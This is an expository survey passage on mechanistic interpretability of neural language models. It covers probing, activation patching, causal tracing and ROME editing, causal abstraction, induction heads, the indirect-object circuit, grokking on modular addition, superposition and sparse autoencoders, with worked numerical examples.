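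In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used probes to study a recurrent language model that had to choose between verbs such as "suggests" and "suggest". Other nouns stood between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet". The probes identified whether the verb should be singular or plural with about 90% accuracy when the model went on to choose correctly, but only about 62% when it chose wrongly. When the model chose wrongly, the information was often already faulty at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

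They therefore stopped the model just after the subject, computed the gradient of the probe's error with respect to the model's activations, and moved the activations slightly toward the correct answer. They then ran the model on the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and on grammatical but nonsensical sentences from 70.7% to 75.6%. This is good evidence that the model used the information the probes had found, but the method would not work as a repair, because the researchers had to know the correct answer to choose the direction of the change.

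Other researchers removed information from the model instead. Ablation, which switches off part of a network, had already shown which neurons an image classifier needed to recognize ski resorts. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Yanai Elazar and three colleagues extended the idea to properties encoded in BERT's vectors. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the directions the probe relied on from the vectors, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer predict the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean BERT used the property to predict words. They also reexamined the order of layers that Tenney and colleagues had reported and reached a different account of what the layers contribute.

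### Activation patching with numbers

Removing part of a model's computation can put the network into a state that no real text would produce, and that alone may change the output. Activation patching avoids much of this problem because the replacement activation comes from another real input.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was an influential early study that used causal interventions on language models. Causal mediation analysis comes from fields such as medicine, where researchers use it to separate a treatment's direct effect from its indirect effects. For example, a drug may affect a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin in this example. They could also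 run the network on the same sentence with and without a change, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

They studied gender bias in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", one version gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. To measure the indirect effect of some neurons, the researchers

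1. run "The man said that" and save the neurons' activations;
2. run "The nurse said that", but replace the same neurons' activations at "nurse" with the saved ones;
3. compare the new probabilities of "he" and "she" with the original ones.

The direct effect comes from the opposite experiment, which changes the sentence to "man" but keeps the neurons at their values for "nurse".

Suppose that patching gives "he" 9% and "she" 15%. (These two numbers are invented.) Researchers now often report how much of the difference between the two sentences the patch recovers:

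recovered share = (patched − original) / (other input − original)

They usually apply this to the logarithm of the ratio, which equals the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words. For "nurse" it is log(3.1/22.4) = −1.98, for "man" it is log(31.5/2.4) = 2.57, and after patching it is log(9/15) = −0.51. The recovered share is

(−0.51 + 1.98) / (2.57 + 1.98) = 1.47 / 4.55 ≈ 0.32

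The patched neurons thus account for about a third of the difference. A share of 0 would mean patching them has no effect. Replacing the whole vector for "nurse" at the start would give a share of 1, because the sentences are otherwise identical.

The result depends on the scale. Without the logarithm, the share is (0.6 − 0.14)/(13.1 − 0.14), which is less than 4%. Someone who reports that a component accounts for a third of an effect has to say what they measured. The shares of different components also don't have to add up to 1, because one component can compensate for another or strengthen it.

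Vig and colleagues found that changing just 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2, mostly in the middle layers, had as much effect on gender bias as changing all of them. When the researchers changed the heads one at a time, the effects added up to within about 11% of the effect of changing them together. This suggests that the heads worked fairly independently on this task. Among neurons, the largest effects came from the word vectors and the first layer.

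### Locating and editing a fact

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau, Yonatan Belinkov and a colleague used a similar method, which they called causal tracing, to find where a larger GPT-2 stores facts. Bau had earlier worked on Network Dissection, and Belinkov on the gender-bias study. The model normally completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the correct answer much less likely. They then ran the noisy version repeatedly, each time restoring the original vector at one position and layer, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

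Restoring vectors in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, mostly from the neurons there rather than from attention. This fitted an existing view of these neurons as a memory. As Ferrando and colleagues explain, each neuron's input weights detect a pattern, and its output weights add a corresponding vector to the residual stream.

Meng and colleagues used this view to change facts in a model with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Let k be the activations of one layer's neurons at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", and let W be the matrix that turns them into an update to the residual stream. ROME first searches for a vector v that would make the model place the tower in Rome. It then replaces W with a matrix W′ for which W′k = v, chosen to alter the outputs for other subjects as little as possible. After the edit, the model also answered differently worded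 questions as if the tower were in Rome. Researchers soon disputed whether a successful edit confirms that tracing had found where the fact was stored.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it represents. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a stricter test in papers including *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes down a complete algorithm, proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and checks whether the algorithm predicts the exact result of every patch.

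A network that adds three numbers x, y and z might use an algorithm that first computes S = x + y and then S + z, with a particular group of neurons holding S. A researcher can test this hypothesis by running the network on (1, 2, 3) while giving those neurons the activations they have on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 instead of its usual 6. If the neurons held only y, it would output 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. Geiger and colleagues called such a swap an interchange intervention. If the network's answers match the algorithm's for all pairs of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that remains correct under these interventions. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report how often the answers match.

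A variable can be distributed across many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes interventions on such variables, and distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find the relevant directions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reverses the procedure by training a network to match a chosen algorithm.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing these methods on four tasks and five language models. One part scores methods for finding circuits. It measures how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behavior and combines the results into one number. Attribution methods, including attribution patching, did best on this part, along with methods that learn which components to keep. The other part scores methods for finding where a model represents a variable from an algorithm. It patches the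 proposed location and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best at finding variables. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into directions learned without labels, did no better than plain neurons. DAS had an advantage because it trains on labeled examples of the kind of intervention the benchmark uses for scoring. The result is therefore stronger evidence about finding variables researchers can already name than about discovering unknown ones.

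The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for a competition in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable influence both helped in finding circuits. The largest improvements in finding variables came from methods that transform the activations with small nonlinear networks. But a flexible enough transformation can carry out part of the computation itself, the same problem that led Hewitt and Manning to keep their probe simple.

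## Circuits in transformers and induction heads

In 2021 Chris Olah and other former OpenAI employees founded the AI company Anthropic, where Olah built a new interpretability team. The team turned from image classifiers to language models. Companies had begun to put these models into products, although even the developers were still discovering what the models could do.

The methods for images did not carry over directly to language models. The Circuits team had read the weights between neurons whose meaning they knew from pictures, but Olah's new team had little success finding such neurons there. Attention heads had no counterpart in InceptionV1. A convolutional weight multiplies one activation, while the weights that set a head's attention combine two vectors, one from the current token and one from an earlier token. The residual stream was also hard to interpret because rotating its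 vectors and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's outputs unchanged, so no single entry of a vector has a special meaning.

The team therefore began with models far simpler than any in use. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers, which had attention heads but no neurons. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, has 96 layers and contains both attention heads and neurons.

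### Splitting a transformer into a sum

Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers added. A last matrix turns that vector into scores for the next token, so each score is also a sum, with a separate term for each head. (This ignores a rescaling step called layer normalization.)

A layer can read what any earlier layer wrote to the residual stream. Multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix gives the connection between them, even if many layers lie in between. A head usually works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that can have thousands, so two heads can easily avoid interfering with each other. But the stream is still crowded, because halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

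A head computes its query, key and value vectors by multiplying the residual stream by matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. A fourth matrix, W_O, turns the head's result into an update to the stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matrices always act in pairs:

score from token i to token j = xᵢᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) xⱼ

output at token i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at token i, and αᵢⱼ is again the attention weight. The first pair, the query-key (QK) circuit, determines which tokens the head reads from. The second, the output-value (OV) circuit, determines what the head writes after reading from a token. Researchers can study the two separately.

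### What zero, one and two layers can compute

A transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current token alone, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which. For example, it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

With one layer of attention, a head can also use an earlier token. If "keep" appeared earlier, for instance, the head can raise the probability that "mind" follows "in". Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices to turn each head into two tables, one for the QK circuit and one for the OV circuit, with an entry for every pair of tokens. The tables explained why a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither covers all three words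 together.

In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier tokens to places where they might come next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. They compared their understanding of this model to understanding a giant linear regression, because the algorithm is understood but far too large for anyone to keep in mind.

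With two layers, a head can use what heads in the first layer wrote. Small models used this mainly to build induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Suppose the text so far is A B C A. An induction head raises the probability of B in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream.
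2. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the final A matches any key that records A as the previous token.
3. The head therefore attends to B, and its OV circuit raises the score for B as the next token.

| Position | Token | Previous token recorded in the stream | Score from the final A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 |

With these invented scores, the attention weight on B is e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 0.95. A single layer cannot do this, because a head's score would depend only on the two tokens it compares, and B contains no information about the token before it.

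The same rule works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues tested it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with the explanation, since the matrices for matching and copying had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if they map tokens to themselves, although this test is imperfect.

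Induction heads also help explain the dispute over attention weights. An induction head's attention map correctly shows that B is the source of the prediction, but not why the head attended to B. That depended on another head in an earlier layer.

### A sudden change during training

The team's next paper proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is a model's use of the text in its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by

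(average loss at the 50th token) − (average loss at the 500th token)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gave the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the 50th, on a geometric average.

In every model with more than one layer, this measure rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training curve showed a bump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

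Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that a key could directly include information about the previous token, which lets a single layer form induction heads. One-layer models now went through the sudden change, and two-layer models did so earlier. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later analyzed the timing in a simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. The time it took an induction head to form grew with the square of the context length.

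The strongest evidence came from ablation, or removing the induction heads. In small models without neurons, this eliminated nearly all of the measured in-context learning. In small models with neurons, the researchers considered the ablations only suggestive, since heads and neurons working together could also produce in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the large models, and had only about 15 snapshots of each from training, compared with 200 for each small model. Their evidence for the large models was mostly that the two changes happened together. They acknowledged that something else could have caused both. If models learn at that point to combine heads across layers, many other mechanisms could form alongside induction heads.

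They also found individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy. One attended to the matching words when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a color and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines in the same category as the current one. Both heads also passed the random-token test for induction heads. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah described the mechanism in terms of features instead of tokens. This makes such behavior less surprising, because a head that can match and copy tokens could do the same with meanings. But a few examples cannot show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

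The measure itself deserved more doubt, because after the sudden change a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same score, although large models are far better at learning a task from examples.

### How much do induction heads explain?

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports a narrower claim than the 2022 claim. Induction heads are central to continuing repeated text, but in larger models they explain only a small part of few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo", which it cannot copy from the prompt.

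*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model prompts with shuffled answers, such as "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens". They then replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with correct answers and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

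Some heads score fairly high on both tests, so removing induction heads can also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it badly, even when they kept the strongest induction heads. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most models, though the gap narrowed with size. Much of the disagreement therefore came from using the same name for few-shot learning and the ability Olsson and colleagues measured.

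Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction heads might help function-vector heads form. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether few-shot learning depends on this earlier stage. They trained a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted. The model became much worse at repeating random sequences, and the sudden change reported in 2022 never happened. Yet on 34 tasks that require more than copying, it scored 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for an ordinary model. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it scored higher than the ordinary model, 22.1% against 15.1%. The experiment shows that few-shot learning does not require the sudden change, but it leaves open whether few-shot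 learning can develop without any induction heads, because the model still had some weak ones.

The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on the model's design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary three-billion-parameter model with one that reuses a block of layers and one that grew during training by duplicating layers. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot learning in all three, but the looped and grown models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did.

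Even models that use their prompts well may do so in different ways. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models made-up word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", with three of the four combinations as examples. The models could combine the definitions to form the missing word or copy an ending from the most similar example. Six models strongly preferred copying, eight strongly preferred the correct form, and three were in between. In one model, the word in the question began to have more influence than the most similar example after 336 to 630 billion training tokens, but accuracy did not pass chance until about 1.5 trillion, long after Olsson and colleagues' measure had leveled off in the models they studied.

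The original account has held up well for copying itself. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on synthetic sequences to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying mechanism. These models copied better than ordinary ones but had only 4 induction heads instead of 13 to 15, presumably because they needed fewer.

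### The indirect-object circuit

In late 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues, working with the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published *Interpretability in the Wild*, which explained a behavior that involves many heads. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Using a form of activation patching, they traced this answer to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which work roughly as follows:

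1. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads carry this information to the last position, where it reduces attention to "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over similar sentences. In the full model, the score for "Mary" exceeded the score for "John" by 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable. With only the circuit intact, the difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original. The result raised hopes because GPT-2 small was a real language model, not one the researchers had simplified for study.

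The explanation had gaps, though. Removing the main name movers reduced the difference by only about 5%, because backup heads took over, and nobody had confirmed why the model had these backups. Some heads worked against the correct answer. Callum McDougall and colleagues later explained one of them as a head that generally suppresses copying. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and they found some, so the circuit was incomplete. They also left the neurons running without explaining them, and their test sentences all came from a few templates.

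### Addition on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues gave a more complete account of a much smaller model in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and becomes accurate on new ones only much later, often abruptly. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113.

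The network treated numbers as angles. On a clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock, and 9 + 5 does leave a remainder of 2 after division by 12. For inputs a and b, the network's score for each possible answer c was approximately a weighted sum of terms

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, an answer off by one would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

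When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the output, the network failed, while removing the others did no harm. They also showed that the circuit formed gradually, well before accuracy on new examples jumped. The jump came as training removed the memorized answers. Researchers hoped that similar measurements could reveal a new ability in a large model before it appeared in tests.

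But Nanda and colleagues explained the neurons mainly by finding a formula that closely fit their behavior. They did not derive from the weights how neurons that add their inputs and set negative sums to zero produce the required products of sines and cosines. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to the network's design could lead it to learn a different method for the same sums. Nanda and colleagues could also use the known mathematics of modular addition to recognize what the network was doing, but no comparable theory exists for most of what a language model does.

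## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers traced circuits in transformers but left the neurons largely unexplained, and even GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them. Single neurons in language models are hard to interpret. In a small model that Anthropic trained, for example, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. A mistake in the first step undermines the other two. Someone who sawed a clock into equal cubes could describe every cube correctly without learning how the clock keeps time. Engineers chose to divide networks into neurons, heads and layers, but the computation a network learns need not divide along the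 same lines. Geoffrey Hinton suggested this in 1981, and neuroscientists have since found polysemantic neurons in animals too.

Polysemantic neurons were a serious problem in InceptionV1, but many other neurons were clean enough to study. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a network into a larger one with a separate neuron for each feature, or to train networks that had no polysemantic neurons. Clean neurons were rare in language models, so polysemantic neurons became the central obstacle. Researchers could not list everything a model represented without knowing which directions in its activation space were features.

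### Two features in one number

Olah's team had suggested in 2020 that neurons are polysemantic because of superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. No one had clearly shown that networks do this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n invented features. Each is 0 with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to compress them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then restore them:

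h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

The column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i. Training minimizes

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Two equally important features can share a single number h. With W = (1, −1) and no constant, the first feature raises h and the second lowers it. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8. The outputs are max(0, 0.8) = 0.8 and max(0, −0.8) = 0, which are both correct. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5.

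The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always output 0 for the other. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The average squared error is then p/3 for dropping a feature and p²/3 for sharing. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.033 to 0.0033, because both features are active at once only 1% of the time. If both are always active, sharing has no advantage.

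The cutoff at zero is essential. For a network without it, the loss is roughly

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which grows when the features' directions are not perpendicular. In a linear network, interference always outweighs the benefit of representing an extra feature. With the cutoff, negative interference adds no error as long as only one feature is active.

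### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues' best-known example has five features of different importance and two dimensions.

| How often each feature is 0 | What the trained network represents |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five, as a pentagon |

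In a regular pentagon, each direction is 72° from its two neighbors and 144° from the other two. Suppose all five vectors have length 1 and only one feature is active, with a value of 1. Before the constant and the cutoff, the output is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its neighbors and −0.81 for the others. The cutoff sets negative values to 0, and a negative constant can bring the neighbors' outputs down to 0 as well. With vectors of length 1.2 and a constant of −0.45, the outputs are almost exactly 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. But a feature with a value of 0.5 would give an output of only 0.27. The trained networks adjusted in the same way, with a slight negative constant and longer vectors.

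When Elhage and colleagues made one of five equally important features rarer, the others moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement abruptly became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, and features that always occurred together tended to be perpendicular. This agrees with the Circuits team's explanation of why InceptionV1 mixed cars with dogs.

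Another experiment tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. A network with 40 neurons had to output the absolute values of 100 numbers. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can do this for only 20 numbers. When the inputs were usually nonzero, each neuron represented one feature. As nonzero inputs became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and the network approximated the absolute values of more than 20 inputs. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for several others, so they would have seemed to represent a single feature to anyone who examined only their strongest activations. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models.

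The experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition. They are weaker evidence about language models because the features were invented and mostly independent. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear which results would carry over.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one explanation for them, though people often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons might represent just ten features, each along a direction that mixes many neurons. Every neuron would then be polysemantic, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and a rotation would separate the features. Bau and colleagues created a milder version of this by replacing a layer's neurons with random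 mixtures of them.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives another example. A single neuron can only be on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each determine a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though no directions overlap.

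Anthropic first tried to build language models without superposition. It even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still hard to interpret. It then gave up on that approach and looked for features in ordinary models after training.

### From photographs to language models

The mathematics for this search came from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a method called sparse coding to represent each small patch of a natural photograph as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Although nothing in the algorithm specified what the entries should look like, most became short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that activate cells in the visual cortex. In 1997 they described dictionaries with more entries than the data had dimensions.

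Word vectors gave researchers a reason to try sparse coding on language. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", lay close to the vector for "queen", suggesting that some directions represented gender or royalty. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued in 2016 that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its meanings. They used sparse coding to separate the meanings of "tie", such as clothing and a drawn match. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the residual stream of a transformer. Lee Sharkey and colleagues then tested a simpler method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), on artificial data with known features, and recovered those features.

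Recovering many features from fewer neurons sounds impossible, since two equations cannot determine three unknowns. It can work if nearly all of the unknowns are zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes the required conditions as

active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ patterns of active features

where ≪ means "far fewer than".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

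An SAE is a second network that takes in an activation vector x from the model under study and tries to reproduce it:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The first line, the encoder, computes how active each feature is. The second, the decoder, adds up the features' directions dᵢ in those proportions. Training adjusts e, c, d and b to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

over billions of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity, so that most features stay at zero. Each dᵢ has length 1. Otherwise the SAE could evade the penalty by making activations smaller and directions longer.

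Suppose that Korean text activates only the first of two neurons, citations activate only the second, and web requests activate both in a ratio of 3 to 4. Both neurons are polysemantic. An SAE could learn three directions:

| Feature | Direction | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | (1, 0) | max(0, x₁ − x₂) |
| Citations | (0, 1) | max(0, x₂ − 2x₁) |
| Web requests | (0.6, 0.8) | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) |

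For the activations (3, 4), the encoder gives 0 for Korean text, 0 for citations and 5 for a web request, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). For (2, 0), only the Korean feature is active. The SAE could also reconstruct (3, 4) exactly with Korean text at 3 and citations at 4. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for that description and 0.5 for a web request alone, so training favors the single feature. This is the right choice only if the model's real features are sparse.

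Older sparse coding methods searched for the best combination of features separately for each input. Bricken and colleagues worried that such methods might be so powerful that they would recover features the model could not access. An SAE computes the combination in a single step, as the model's own layers do.

### 4,096 features from 512 neurons

Two groups reported results on language models within weeks of each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They scored features with an OpenAI method that doesn't need human raters. A language model writes a description of a feature based on passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on new text. The score is the correlation between predicted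 and actual activations. The first five features in one dictionary scored from −0.11 to 0.57. The lowest-scoring feature was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", and one that responded to the letter W scored 0.55.

On average, SAE features in the residual stream scored higher than the stream's individual entries, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced feature values in an indirect-object sentence with those from a sentence about someone else. They needed fewer and smaller changes to reproduce the other sentence's output with SAE features than with principal component analysis, one of the two standard methods.

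Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, and their main dictionary had 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of foreign languages, so someone who studied only neurons would have missed the feature. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's.

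They had picked that feature because it was easy to test. To judge typical ones, Adam Jermyn, a team member, rated samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even guess what it responded to. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. In a larger automated test, Claude used descriptions of features and neurons to pick out the tokens each made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

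Bricken and colleagues also tested how much of the layer's function the features captured. When they replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the layer kept 79% of its contribution to the model's predictions. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. After these results Olah was much more optimistic about superposition, and *What are polysemantic neurons* quotes him calling it "primarily an engineering problem".

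### Dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4

Researchers scaled up sparse autoencoders quickly. By May 2024, Anthropic had trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model (Templeton, Conerly et al., *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

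Many features were far more abstract than the one for Arabic script. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Other features responded to flattery, deception or security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against concluding much from these features, because a model can have a feature for lying without lying itself. Changing a feature's value could also change the model's behavior. In a public demonstration, Anthropic kept the bridge feature at a high value, and the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

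Two weeks later OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty on activity with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k most active features and sets the rest to zero. Removing the penalty corrects a bias, because an SAE trained with it systematically understates activations. In the example above, the SAE can lower its loss by setting the web request to 4.95 instead of 5, since the error grows by only 0.0025 while the penalty falls by 0.005.

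Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also reduced the number of dead features, which stop activating during training and waste computation. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, 65% of features were dead. OpenAI's had only 7%, partly because the researchers added a loss term that trained dead features to predict what the active ones missed.

### What the dictionaries miss

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the measure that Bricken and colleagues had used, which compares the reconstruction with setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream destroys the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure. The 10% figure is more informative, though it does not mean that the dictionary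 captured 10% of what GPT-4 had learned.

Some of the missing information consists of rare features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them in its largest dictionary. Bigger dictionaries help, but the trend Gao and colleagues fitted suggested that some error would remain at any size. One possible reason is that not everything in the activations is a sum of single directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some features have a more complicated geometry, but argues that sparse coding can still find structure in them.

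Dictionary size also affects which features appear. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as text. With 4,096 they found three, and with 16,384 many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting and thought it fairly harmless, since a small dictionary could serve as a summary of a large one. But there is no obvious size at which to stop enlarging the dictionary. One with a separate entry for every possible activation would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them.

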